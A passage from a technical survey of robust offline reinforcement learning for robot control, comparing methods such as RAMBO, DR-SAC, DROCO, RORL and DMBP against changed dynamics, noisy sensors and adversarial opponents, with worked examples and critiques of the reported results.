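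RAMBO did poorly in mazes, averaging a score of 11 compared with 63 for IQL. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may act too aggressively in mazes and hit the walls. RAMBO also did worse than most other methods on datasets that mix mediocre and expert behavior. But in a small one-step problem, it did better than COMBO, a related method that lowers the value estimates directly. COMBO's penalties created false peaks in the Q-function from the start, where the policy could get stuck. RAMBO's pessimism grows gradually, so its policy was less likely to settle on a poor action early.

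With a larger λ, the same scheme could in principle protect against changed dynamics. The engineers would then have to choose λ based on the fault they expect, as with the penalties in the linear methods. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, whose radius experiments appear above, does test an adapted model under noise.

### DR-SAC's robust update

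DR-SAC, the distributionally robust version of soft actor-critic, places an explicit KL ball around the nominal model. Cui and colleagues start from SAC's definition of value, which includes the reward for randomness:

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)]

The expectation is over the policy's actions, and the temperature α sets how much weight randomness gets. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). At α = 0.12, the initial value in the experiments, it chooses an action about 2.3 times as often as one whose Q-value is 0.1 lower.

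Ordinary SAC updates Q(s, a) toward the reward plus the discounted average of V(s′). DR-SAC replaces the average by the KL worst case, in the dual form given earlier:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βρ }

Cui and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of actions, repeating this update evaluates any given policy under its worst model, and alternating this evaluation with policy improvement converges to the best robust policy. Their experiments use continuous actions and neural networks, which the proofs do not cover.

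The best β differs between state-action pairs, so an exact update requires a separate optimization for every record. Cui and colleagues instead train one network, g(s, a), to output β for every pair, exchanging the maximum and the average as robust fitted Q-iteration does. On a pendulum task, 8,000 training steps with exact optimization took 260 minutes, while 10,000 steps with the learned g took 4.7 minutes and gave about the same robustness. As in robust fitted Q-iteration, an imperfect g makes the value estimate too low rather than too high, provided the estimate of the nominal distribution is accurate.

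### Generating the missing next states

The expectation inside the logarithm is harder to handle. As noted earlier, continuous logs usually contain only one next state for each state and action. Cui and colleagues show what happens if the learner uses it alone. The logarithm and the exponential cancel:

−β log exp(−V(s′)/β) − βρ = V(s′) − βρ

The expression reaches its maximum at β = 0, where it equals V(s′), so the robust update reduces to the ordinary one. Robust fitted Q-iteration avoids this problem because its dual contains only a plain average.

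DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two networks. The encoder compresses a logged transition into a short random code, and the decoder reconstructs the next state from the code, the state and the action. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To generate possible next states for a logged state and action, DR-SAC draws several codes from that distribution, decodes them, and averages exp(−V(s′)/β) over the results.

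The spread of these generated states determines how cautious the policy becomes. If their values are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the worst-case value is the mean minus σ√(2ρ). For the pendulum, the radius ρ is 0.5, so the worst case is one standard deviation below the mean.

In a deterministic simulator, however, the true σ is zero. A perfect generative model would produce the same next state every time, and DR-SAC would reduce to ordinary SAC. The simulated pendulum and robots in these experiments have deterministic physics, so any caution there must come from spread that the autoencoder adds. That spread may still be useful because it lowers the value of actions whose results the network predicts poorly, and of actions that lead to states where a small error changes the value sharply, such as when a robot is about to fall. But the spread reflects how well the autoencoder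 fits the data, and its size has no established relation to how much a joint may stiffen.

On the pendulum with a changed mass, DR-SAC kept its advantage over SAC when the autoencoder's codes had 5 to 20 numbers, out of a tested range of 1 to 50. Replacing the autoencoder with a normalizing flow, another type of generative model, made results unstable even on the unchanged pendulum. A diffusion model worked about as well as the autoencoder but took at least 4.5 times as long to train.

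Cui and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss due to an inaccurate generative model. The bound contains an exponential factor whose exponent is the largest possible value divided by a lower limit on β, and that limit is at most one half. With values up to 100, the factor is at least e²⁰⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a practical model.

### Results of DR-SAC

The experiments cover five simulated tasks: a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a lunar lander, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), and HalfCheetah. For each task, Cui and colleagues trained a policy, replaced 30 or 50 percent of its actions with random ones, and recorded a million transitions. DR-SAC needs such varied data because, unlike BCQ, it does not keep the policy near logged actions. Its main protection against choosing actions with overestimated values is to use the lowest estimate from two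 or five Q-networks.

| Task | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20 percent | 35 percent better than SAC |
| Cart and pole | Sensor noise with standard deviation 0.2 or 0.3 | More than 75 percent better than SAC |
| Lunar lander | Engine power reduced by 20 percent | About 240, all other methods below 180 |
| Lunar lander | Engine power reduced by 30 percent | 9.8 times SAC's reward |
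| Reacher | Higher joint damping | Clearly better than SAC |
| HalfCheetah | Back-joint damping changed by up to 50 percent | Above 6,300, while SAC fell below 5,950 |

The claim of "up to 9.8 times" the baseline's reward comes from a single point, the lander with 30 percent less engine power. The ratio is this large mostly because SAC did so badly. DR-SAC earned 240 with full power, so if it earned no more than that with weaker engines, SAC earned less than 25. Rewards in this task can also be zero or negative, and a baseline close to zero can make the ratio as large as you like. The result at 20 percent less power is easier to interpret. DR-SAC lost almost nothing, and every other method scored at least 60 points lower than it did. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC's advantage was only about 6 percent.

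The comparison with robust fitted Q-iteration is less clear. Cui and colleagues chose a radius for each task based on DR-SAC's robustness, then used the same number for robust fitted Q-iteration, even though its uncertainty set is defined by total variation rather than KL divergence. The radius was 0.75 on the cart task. For Gaussian next states, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.75 has a total variation distance of only 0.46. In a deterministic task with a fail state, a total variation radius of 0.75 has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.25. Robust fitted Q-iteration might have performed better with a separately tuned radius.

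Robust fitted Q-iteration performed poorly even on the unchanged pendulum and HalfCheetah. Cui and colleagues suggest that its base algorithm, BCQ, does not suit logs with many random actions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Panaganti and colleagues got good results on Hopper with 30 percent random actions, the same share as in the HalfCheetah data here. The first version of Cui and colleagues' paper reports that the two robust methods did about equally well on Reacher with changed damping, but the conference version mentions only the gain over SAC.

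DR-SAC is much faster to train:

| Training time in minutes | SAC | DR-SAC | Ordinary fitted Q-iteration | Robust fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 2 | 4 | 7 | 93 |
| Lunar lander | 16 | 36 | 17 | 238 |
| Reacher | 13 | 32 | 14 | 159 |

Most of the difference in training time comes from the number of gradient steps taken on g in each round. Cui and colleagues used five for DR-SAC and 1,000 for robust fitted Q-iteration. They call 1,000 the default, but Panaganti and colleagues' description of the algorithm has one step per batch. With five steps, robust fitted Q-iteration needed only 12 minutes on the lander, a third of DR-SAC's time, but its reward on the unchanged lander fell from 201 to 176, compared with 240 for DR-SAC.

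### DROCO and data from a second environment

Engineers may have only a short log from the robot they want to control, but a long one from an imperfect simulator or an older version of the robot. A policy trained on both logs has to handle the different dynamics behind the longer log and any changes to the robot after training. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the robot's own environment the target and the environment that produced the longer log the source.

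They show that existing methods for combining such data handle only the first problem. They trained IGDF, which filters the source data, on Hopper, using a million source transitions from a version with restricted joints. Its return fell by 40.9 percent under a medium change to the target robot's joints and by 72.4 percent under a large one. With only a tenth of the target data, the drops were larger at every level of change.

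DROCO updates the Q-function with the ordinary Bellman update for target records and with the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around the source dynamics for source records. Both updates are in-sample, so the maximum over next actions includes only actions the logged policy might have taken, and other actions cannot inflate the Bellman target.

To make the worst case computable, Qiao and colleagues replace the uncertain model by a perturbed state. The value of the recorded next state s′ becomes the lowest value of any state within a distance ε of it:

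r + γ E[ min over s̄ within ε of s′ of V(s̄) ]

Kuang and colleagues use a similar replacement. A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance moved, while the perturbed-state formula limits the distance of each move, so the two differ, although Qiao and colleagues call them equivalent. At a radius of one degree, the ball allows the earlier one-in-forty chance of a 40-degree fall. If staying upright is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, that chance lowers the value to 9.75. The perturbed-state formula rules out the fall, so the value stays at 10.

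The theory requires ε to be large enough that the neighborhood of each source outcome contains every outcome the target robot could produce. The learned values then do not exceed the true values on the target robot. Any remaining ε protects against later changes. For example, if ε is 3 degrees and the two robots' next states differ by up to 2 degrees, the policy has a margin of 1 degree. Because of the difference between the two forms, this margin must apply to each next state, not just to the average.

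A larger ε makes the estimates more pessimistic. They can be too low by up to 2γεK/(1 − γ), where K is the most that the value can change per unit of distance. With ε = 3 degrees, K = 0.1 per degree and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 59.

### From a fixed radius to an ensemble

The practical version of DROCO does not use ε. It trains several dynamics models on the target data and asks each one what the target robot would have done with the state and action of a source record. The update then uses

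r + γ [ (1 − β) V(s′) + β min over i of V(s′ᵢ) ]

where s′ is the next state in the source log and s′ᵢ is the prediction of model i. If the source outcome is worth 9 and the predictions are worth 8, 7 and 5, the bracket is 5 for β = 1 and 7 for β = 0.5. At β = 1, the source outcome no longer matters, and the record only supplies a state, an action and a reward. At β = 0.1, the source robot's dynamics still have nine tenths of the weight.

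This change weakens the link to later faults. The models disagree mainly because the target data are limited, so with more data their predictions converge and the minimum approaches the value on the unchanged robot. The ensemble then behaves like a confidence region that shrinks as data are added, but protection against stiff joints needs a region with a fixed radius. DROCO has no setting for how much the robot may change.

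The ensemble may also fail to predict some of the target robot's outcomes, so the learned values can again be too high. Qiao and colleagues bound this error, but the bound is still 41 times the largest reward with γ = 0.99 and five models, each within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the true dynamics. To limit the effect of bad estimates, DROCO adjusts β and applies a Huber loss to source records. As with corrupted data, that loss can also reduce the influence of real but rare falls. DROCO then trains the policy with IQL.

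### Scores and losses under perturbation

Qiao and colleagues first tested DROCO on unchanged target robots, using source data from versions with restricted joints. Its average score over 16 datasets from four simulated robots was 69.1, compared with 60.6 for OTDF, the next best method, and 57.8 for IQL trained on the combined logs. DROCO scored highest on nine of the 16 datasets.

Qiao and colleagues then changed the target robot's dynamics in three ways. Kinematic perturbations restrict how far its joints can turn, and morphological perturbations change its body parts. A min-Q perturbation replaces each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest Q-value under the policy. The first two come in easy, medium and hard versions, and the third has a numerical scale. They measure robustness by the percentage of its unperturbed score that a policy loses.

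The table shows results for HalfCheetah policies trained with expert data and a source robot with restricted joints. The scores are calculated from the reported losses and the unperturbed scores.

| Perturbation | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Kinematic, easy | 54.4 (−19.3%) | Below 39.8 (more than −50%) | Below 23.8 (more than −50%) |
| Morphological, easy | 39.0 (−42.1%) | 29.9 (−62.4%) | 10.0 (−78.9%) |
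| Min-Q, scale 0.2 | 41.9 (−37.9%) | 21.0 (−73.6%) | 7.6 (−84.0%) |

DROCO also has the highest score under every perturbation, which matters because percentages alone can favor a policy that was poor to begin with. On the unchanged robot, it scores 12 points lower than OTDF. Neither competitor was designed for changes after training, so the comparison does not show whether DROCO beats other robust methods. The min-Q test also depends on the Q-function that guides it. If each policy is attacked using its own Q-function, a policy with an inaccurate Q-function faces a weaker attack.

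Qiao and colleagues attribute the 42.1 percent loss to the source log, which has no examples of changed body parts, whereas the kinematic test resembles the source robot's own restriction. If this is correct, engineers should look for source data from machines with the fault they expect, because a general-purpose simulator log may help less. However, the experiment does not rule out that the "easy" morphological change is simply harder than the kinematic one.

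The best β varied by task (0.1 for Hopper with medium-quality data and 1.0 for Walker2d), and settings up to 1 worked for most tasks. Qiao and colleagues conclude that taking the minimum over the ensemble underestimates values more often than it overestimates them. They also found that neither DROCO nor its competitors achieved meaningful results on mazes with changed layouts or on a robotic hand.

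If the engineers can interact with one of the environments, they can use a hybrid method such as HYDRO, which combines offline data with online interaction (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Hybrid Cross-Domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Qiao and colleagues note that HYDRO addresses only one of the two mismatches, while DROCO addresses both and uses only logged data.

### Data, cost and typical failures

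| | RAMBO | DR-SAC | DROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Missing data | Changed dynamics | Source data with other dynamics, and later changes |
| Data | One log | One log with varied actions | A target log and a larger source log |
| Networks besides policy and critics | Ensemble of dynamics models | Autoencoder and g | Ensemble of dynamics models |
| Added computation | Repeated simulation and model updates | 2 to 2.5 times the training time of SAC | Training the ensemble, then several predictions per source record |
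| Setting that controls pessimism | λ | ρ, together with the autoencoder's spread | β, together with the ensemble's disagreement |

DR-SAC can fail if its generative model produces next states with too little or too much spread. If the generated states are nearly identical, the policy is no more robust than SAC, whatever the radius. If they are too widely spread, the worst case includes outcomes that no plausible fault would cause. Engineers can check for both problems by comparing the spread of the generated states with the recorded outcomes in held-out runs. They should also compare the spread in the generated states' values with the loss of value they expect from the fault, because a model that fits the logs perfectly may still have too little spread to cover changed physics.

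RAMBO trains its adversary against a policy that is also changing, so training can be unstable. On Walker2d with mixed medium and expert data, the standard deviation across runs was 21 points with the best setting and 31 with the setting chosen offline. Large or unsteady Q-values during training are a warning sign that can be checked without a test environment. Another is a falling likelihood on held-out records, which would mean that the adversary has started to distort transitions that the data cover well.

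The greater danger with DROCO is excessive pessimism, because the lowest of several predictions falls as the number of models grows, even if each model is unbiased. If the predicted values have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of five is about 5.8 too low on average, and the lowest of ten about 7.7. Enlarging the ensemble therefore requires choosing β again.

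## Training against perturbed observations

A faulty sensor does not change the robot's dynamics, so a log from a healthy robot already describes them. But the log contains no false readings, so engineers have to generate some. They can train the policy on generated readings close to the recorded ones, or train a separate model to correct a reading before the policy acts on it.

### Smooth policies and overrated states

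Suppose the edge of the plank is 40 cm from its center line, the logs contain positions up to 35 cm, and the position sensor may be off by 10 cm. If the robot stands at 35 cm and the sensor reads 45, the right command is the one for 35, so the policy should respond to both readings in much the same way. But if the robot really is at 45 cm, it has stepped off the plank, and the value of its position is 0 instead of 10. A Q-function smoothed over the same 10 cm gives both positions a value near 10, so training a policy on these values doesn't teach it to avoid the unseen position.

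In *RORL*, the method that failed on corrupted logs in an earlier comparison, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) try to get the first effect without the second. They first attack Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the values of actions missing from the log. On a Walker2d log, small errors in the readings noticeably changed CQL's Q-values and cut its return. Adding smoothness terms to CQL's training helped, most of all against large errors.

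### The terms of RORL

RORL builds on soft actor-critic with ten Q-functions and uses their lowest value in the Bellman target. It adds three terms, each using states ŝ from the ε-ball B(s) around a recorded state s.

The first makes the policy smooth by penalizing

max over ŝ in B(s) of D_J(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where D_J is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The earlier bound on the loss of value was informative only for total variation distances up to about 0.01. To guarantee such a distance, training would have to push D_J down to 0.0002, which for Gaussian policies means a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in the action. The term makes the policy steadier, but nobody should expect it to reach that level.

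The second term makes each Q-function smooth. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), its loss is

max over ŝ in B(s) of { (1 − τ)δ² if δ > 0, τδ² otherwise }

Yang and colleagues set τ = 0.2, which penalizes overrating a perturbed state four times as heavily as underrating it by the same amount. This penalty has a weight of only 0.0001 in the total loss, against 1 for the Bellman error. Overrating a perturbed state by 10 therefore adds 0.008 to the loss, about as much as a Bellman error of 0.09.

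The third term lowers values near the edge of the data. It draws a perturbed state ŝ, lets the current policy choose an action â there, and moves each Q-function toward

Q(ŝ, â) − λu(ŝ, â)

where u is the standard deviation of the ten estimates. To illustrate with five estimates, values of 12, 11, 9, 5 and 3 give u = 3.5, while values between 7.8 and 8.2 give about 0.14. Both sets average 8, but with λ = 1 only the first drops appreciably. The target always lies below the current estimate, so the pressure continues for as long as the Q-functions disagree. In most Hopper and some Walker2d tasks, Yang and colleagues reduce λ during training, since a large penalty would eventually make all values negative.

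Finding the worst ŝ exactly would take a lot of computation, so RORL draws 10 or 20 random points from the ball and keeps the worst. With 17 coordinates, this search is weak. If an action responds equally to all of them, the largest shift among 20 random points is on average only about 30 percent of the largest possible shift. Yang and colleagues also tried a gradient search, which more than doubled the training time but produced policies that were about equally robust.

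They prove a bound for linear models in which smoothing reduces the uncertainty penalty, because each pair of a recorded and a perturbed state counts as additional evidence. In the simplest case, m records add mε²/3 to this evidence in every direction, or about 33 for a million records and ε = 0.01. The proof assumes that neighboring states have nearly the same value and that the targets for unseen actions are correct, which fails at the edge of the plank. The bound covers only the return with accurate sensors, so it doesn't guarantee performance when observations are perturbed.

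### Attacks and scores

The tests used three attacks, all with access to normalized readings and a limit ε on the error in each coordinate:

- The random attack draws a reading uniformly from the ε-ball.
- The action-difference attack looks for the reading that changes the policy's action distribution most.
- The minimum-Q attack looks for the reading that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

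The last two have a sampling version, which picks the worst of 50 random readings, and a stronger version, which improves 20 random starting points by gradient steps. The table gives scores on the medium-quality Walker2d log, averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 0.3. EDAC is an offline method that trains its Q-functions to differ from one another, and SAC-10 is soft actor-critic with ten Q-functions and no other additions.

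| Attack | RORL | EDAC | SAC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.1 | 95.1 | 48.2 |
| Action difference, sampling | 91.0 | 68.3 | 37.0 |
| Action difference, gradient | 56.9 | 37.2 | 23.0 |
| Minimum Q, sampling | 71.0 | 62.1 | 29.2 |
| Minimum Q, gradient | 43.3 | 35.9 | 18.5 |

Engineers who expect only random noise would gain nothing from RORL on this task. Its advantage appears when someone chooses the errors.

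Yang and colleagues also report an average that gives larger attacks more weight. Subtracting it from twice the plain average gives an average that favors small attacks, so the two together show how the scores change with ε. The numbers below are averages over all five attacks.

| Medium-quality log | RORL, small ε | EDAC, small ε | RORL, large ε | EDAC, large ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 80.2 | 73.2 | 62.2 | 46.2 |
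| Hopper | 73.7 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 37.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 50.0 | 47.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 |

On Walker2d, RORL's lead over EDAC more than doubles as the observation errors grow. Under the largest sampled minimum-Q attack, the lead was 37.3 points, and it rose to 51.2 when the attacker used the same Q-functions against both policies. An attacker who relies on EDAC's own, less smooth Q-functions apparently finds less damaging errors. On HalfCheetah, the lead is only a few points at any error size.

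Without any attack, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 82.9 for EDAC with up to 50 Q-functions and 71.2 for EDAC with ten. Yang and colleagues trained separate RORL policies for these clean tests, with ε of at most 0.01, and for the attacks, with ε up to 0.07. The 85.7 average therefore doesn't show how well a policy trained for large errors performs when its observations are accurate.

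### Which terms matter, and what they cost

When the terms were removed one at a time on the Walker2d log, removing the one that lowers values reduced performance under attack more than removing either smoothing term. The full method averaged 71.2. It scored 65.3 without policy smoothing, 68.7 without Q smoothing, and 45.2 without the term that lowers values. Keeping that term but applying it only at recorded states gave 52.4, so it has to be applied at perturbed states to have its full effect.

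Q smoothing contributes little, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the ten Q-functions already present. The smoothing term's tiny weight may be another reason. Also, only the policy runs on the robot, so a Q-function that isn't smooth does harm only through the policy it trains.

Adding smoothing to other methods helped little. It slightly improved IQL on two robots and had almost no effect on the third. On Walker2d, it made EDAC slightly better against errors between 0.2 and 0.3 but clearly worse overall. The need to lower value estimates also varies by task. On HalfCheetah, ten Q-functions were already pessimistic enough, so Yang and colleagues switched off the third term.

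A thousand training steps on Hopper took 29.6 seconds, compared with 12.7 for SAC-10 and 17.9 for EDAC. A full run of three million steps therefore takes about 25 hours, compared with about 11 for SAC-10 and 15 for EDAC. The trained policy is an ordinary network and takes no longer to choose an action.

### Repairing the observation with DMBP

Engineers who already have a good policy may prefer to leave it alone and clean its input. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, train a diffusion model to estimate the true state from the noisy reading, the previous action and the last few estimates. Training needs only a clean log:

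1. Take a sequence of consecutive states and actions.
2. Add noise to the current state s, giving s̃ = √ᾱ s + √(1 − ᾱ) e, where e is standard normal noise and ᾱ, a number below 1, sets its strength.
3. Train a network to predict e from s̃, the noise strength, the previous action and the four preceding states.
4. Subtract the predicted noise, put the repaired state into the history in place of the true one, and repeat for the next state in the sequence.

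For example, let s = 2, e = 1 and ᾱ = 0.99. The noisy value is 2.09. If the network predicts 0.9 for e, the repaired value is (2.09 − 0.09)/0.995, or 2.01. The network can make such predictions because it uses the history. If the robot leaned 10 degrees a moment ago and the last command should have brought it to 11, a reading of 15 is probably wrong.

On the robot, the model removes noise from each reading in up to ten small steps. The steps are partly random, so the model repairs each reading 50 times in parallel and passes the average to the policy.

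Step 4 deals with errors that build up. A diffusion model normally trains on true histories, but on the robot its history consists of its own estimates, so an error in one estimate distorts the next. Training on a sequence of repaired states trains the network to work from an imperfect history. On expert Hopper data, the version trained on single steps got worse as training went on. Sequences of six steps prevented this, and longer ones did not help further. Two steps were enough for HalfCheetah and four for Walker2d.

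Yang and Xu tested DMBP with five offline methods. The table shows results under Gaussian noise for RORL and Diffusion Q-Learning, which uses a diffusion model as its policy. "Replay" logs contain all the data a policy collected while it was learning.

| Log and noise | RORL, no noise | RORL, noise | RORL with DMBP | Diffusion Q-Learning, no noise | Diffusion Q-Learning, noise | Diffusion Q-Learning with DMBP |
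|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert, 0.10 | 108.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 |
| HalfCheetah replay, 0.15 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 47.7 | 24.2 | 44.6 |
| Hopper expert, 0.10 | 110.4 | 24.1 | 37.5 | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 |
| Hopper replay, 0.15 | 103.1 | 51.1 | 104.2 | 95.7 | 17.9 | 72.2 |
| Walker2d expert, 0.15 | 104.8 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 109.6 | 30.5 | 94.5 |
| Walker2d replay, 0.15 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 93.1 | 19.2 | 91.3 |

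On replay logs, DMBP restores most of the lost score. It restores much less for HalfCheetah and Hopper on expert logs, probably because an expert visits a narrow range of states, so the model has no examples of what happens outside it. On Walker2d, RORL does nearly as well without DMBP.

Differences in noise scale and training settings may explain why RORL does poorly on some of these logs but resisted random attacks in its own paper. Yang and Xu added noise in the original units, not to normalized readings as in the RORL paper, so the same noise level can be a much larger error. They also used the recommended settings for each log. For expert and replay logs, the RORL paper lists only the settings for clean tests, with ε of at most 0.01, so the RORL policies here had probably not been trained for errors this large.

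Scores fell with the repair in 9 of the 150 comparisons in the two main tables, six of them with RORL. The largest drop was for RORL under a minimum-Q attack on Hopper with expert data, from 79.8 to 59.4, although both scores varied widely between tests. The attacker accounted for the repair by drawing 20 readings, repairing each one and choosing the worst result. It did not search with gradients, which had made the attacks on RORL much more damaging.

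### Missing coordinates and constant errors

When a broken sensor returns no reading, DMBP can fill in the missing coordinates the way diffusion models fill in missing parts of an image. It starts with random values for those coordinates and removes noise from the whole state step by step. After each step, it replaces the coordinates it can still observe with their actual readings, with noise added to match that step. This takes 100 steps instead of ten, and it repeats each step several times to make the filled-in coordinates consistent with the observed ones.

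Yang and Xu hid between one and five coordinates, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two robots. They tested hiding each coordinate on its own, and 30 random groups for each larger number. On replay logs, policies with DMBP scored only slightly lower than they did with complete readings. Yang and Xu left the first state of every run intact.

That intact first state also matters for noisy readings, because DMBP's derivation assumes it is known exactly. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) studies sensors with an unknown offset, such as the tilt sensor that reads two degrees high, and reports that DMBP underperforms there without further help because it relies on a true initial state. A constant offset is hard to detect from the history alone, since a new reading that is two degrees too high matches past estimates that are also two degrees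 too high. The paper therefore subtracts a forecast of the offset first, then uses DMBP to remove the remaining noise. It also notes that engineers must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and size of noise, which they may not know in advance.

*ADG* notes that DMBP also needs clean training data, so engineers would have to restore a corrupted log before training on it. DMBP delays every action, because the robot has to wait for the observation to be repaired, whereas RORL's extra computation happens during training.

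### Two bridges in fog

Nakanishi and colleagues describe a traveler choosing between a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one, a problem that neither smoothing nor repair solves. Suppose the traveler is a robot that receives a reward of 10 for crossing the narrow bridge and 8 for crossing the wide one. In clear weather the robot never falls, so it should take the narrow bridge. In fog it misjudges its position and falls with probability 0.1 at each of the five steps on the narrow bridge, and with probability 0.001 at each of the 20 steps on the wide one. Its expected reward is then 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, on the narrow bridge and about 7.8 on the wide one, so it should take the wide bridge.

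A policy that heads for the narrow bridge whatever the reading at the fork has no smoothing loss there, but it still takes the wrong route. RORL's values do not correct this, because its Bellman target assumes that the policy reads the next state accurately, so the narrow bridge keeps its clear-weather value of 10. DMBP may reduce the errors on the bridge, but a policy trained without accounting for fog still chooses the route.

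A learner can bring future misreadings into the values by changing the target to

r + γ min over ŝ in B(s′) of Σ π(b | ŝ) Q(s′, b)

where the sum runs over the actions b. This is the worst-case evaluation for the state-adversarial process, applied to one record. A fixed log has everything the formula needs. It supplies the true next state s′, the engineers choose the ball, and the policy and Q-function come from training. The trouble is that a false reading may lead the policy to an action that the log never shows in s′. The minimum then favors actions whose values the Q-function happens to underrate, and the fear of fog gets mixed up with a lack of data.

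Nakanishi and colleagues use a softer form of this target. Earlier work trained the adversary as a second learner, in alternation with the policy, which took about twice as many interactions with the environment. They prove that the adversary's value function is the policy's own with the sign reversed, so no second learner is needed. Their adversary pays a price α for departing from a fixed distribution over readings, such as a uniform one over the ball. With a KL penalty, and leaving out the reward for randomness, the next-state value becomes

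−α log E[exp(−Q̄(ŝ)/α)]

where Q̄(ŝ) is the average value in the true state of the actions the policy takes when it reads ŝ. If three equally likely readings lead to values of 10, 9 and 2, the result is 3.1 for α = 1 and 6.3 for α = 10, compared with a plain average of 7.

Their learner reuses stored transitions but also collects new ones, and they leave offline learning out of scope. On a fixed log, their target would need protection against actions missing from the log, perhaps through a penalty like the third term of RORL. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also combines repair with caution, but does so by pairing a diffusion model with Q-learning that is pessimistic about the true state. Offline work has mostly taken a simpler approach, and *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*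 (2024) describes lowering the policy's sensitivity to small input changes as the typical defense.

### Certificates

Test scores measure a policy's performance against the attacks tried, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size. Certificates differ in what they bound.

The easiest quantity to limit is the action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) builds the policy from Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by at most L times the change in the input. If L = 2 and no coordinate of the observation is off by more than 0.1, no motor command changes by more than 0.2. This guarantee holds on both bridges, but a change that is harmless on the wide one may send the robot over the side of the narrow one.

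*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies a fixed policy's return by computing a lower confidence bound on the policy's value when an attacker may change each observation within a threshold. The method uses a smoothed version of the policy and needs only a log of transitions and the distribution of starting states.

Smoothing in this sense usually means adding Gaussian noise to each reading. An attack then only shifts the mean of the policy's input, so the earlier figures for shifted Gaussians limit how much the policy's actions can change. For any network, an error of half the noise's standard deviation in one coordinate changes the action probabilities by at most 0.197 in total variation, and the same error in all 17 coordinates changes them by at most 0.70. More noise tightens the limit for a given error, but the policy then acts on less accurate readings even without an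 attack. In standard randomized smoothing, the guarantee applies to the policy with the added noise, so that is the policy to deploy.

The bound on the return does not cover larger errors or changed dynamics, and computing it does not improve the policy. It also depends on the usual requirements for evaluating a policy from a log, including records of the states and actions that the policy would visit. Still, engineers can use it to compare policies by their return. At the fork, engineers with one policy for each bridge could compute both lower bounds and deploy the policy with the higher one, if the log contains enough crossings of each bridge.

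## Training against perturbed actions and opponents

A motor fault or an opponent's move changes what a command does, unlike a wrong sensor reading, so the learner needs records of what followed such disturbances or a chance to try them. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer learns from logs in which an opponent was active. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a log without disturbances and collects experience of them afterwards.

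### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turn offline reinforcement learning into a prediction task. They write each recorded run as a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns to predict each action from the part of the sequence just before it. Training minimizes the squared error for continuous actions and the cross-entropy for discrete ones. There is no Bellman update, so the method never takes a maximum over actions missing from the log.

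At test time, the engineers enter a target return, and the model outputs an action that tended to precede such a return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target, so a target of 100 becomes 97 after a reward of 3. On nine D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, this method averaged a score of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 46.4 for plain imitation.

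Those simulators are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so commands that once earned a high return will earn it again from the same start. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that relying on past returns can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In its gambling task, one gamble yields 5 or −15 and another yields 1 or −6, each with equal probability, while a safe action always yields 1. If the log contains random choices, a third of the runs that earned 1 come from the second gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

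Their method, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups that carry no information about luck, then labels each run with its group's average return. In the gambling task, runs can be grouped by action, which gives labels of −5, −2.5 and 1. A model conditioned on the highest label takes the safe action. In the experiments, ESPER earned the full return of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer earned about zero.

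### Weak opponents in the log

A weak opponent can mislead the model in the same way luck can. Suppose the robot has to push another robot out of a ring. It can charge or hold its ground, and the opponent sees this choice before responding. The payoffs are modeled on an example in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Xiaohang Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024).

| Robot's action | Return for each reply | Average | Worst case |
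|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Sidestep 0, block 5, retreat 6 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Hold | Push 1, retreat 6 | 3.5 | 1 |

If both robots acted at random in the logged data, a third of the charges and half of the holds led to a return of 6. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 6 therefore charges 40 percent of the time, and it averages only 0.6 against an opponent that always picks its best reply. ESPER compares the average returns, 3.67 for charging and 3.5 for holding, so it always charges and gets 0 against that opponent, although holding would guarantee 1.

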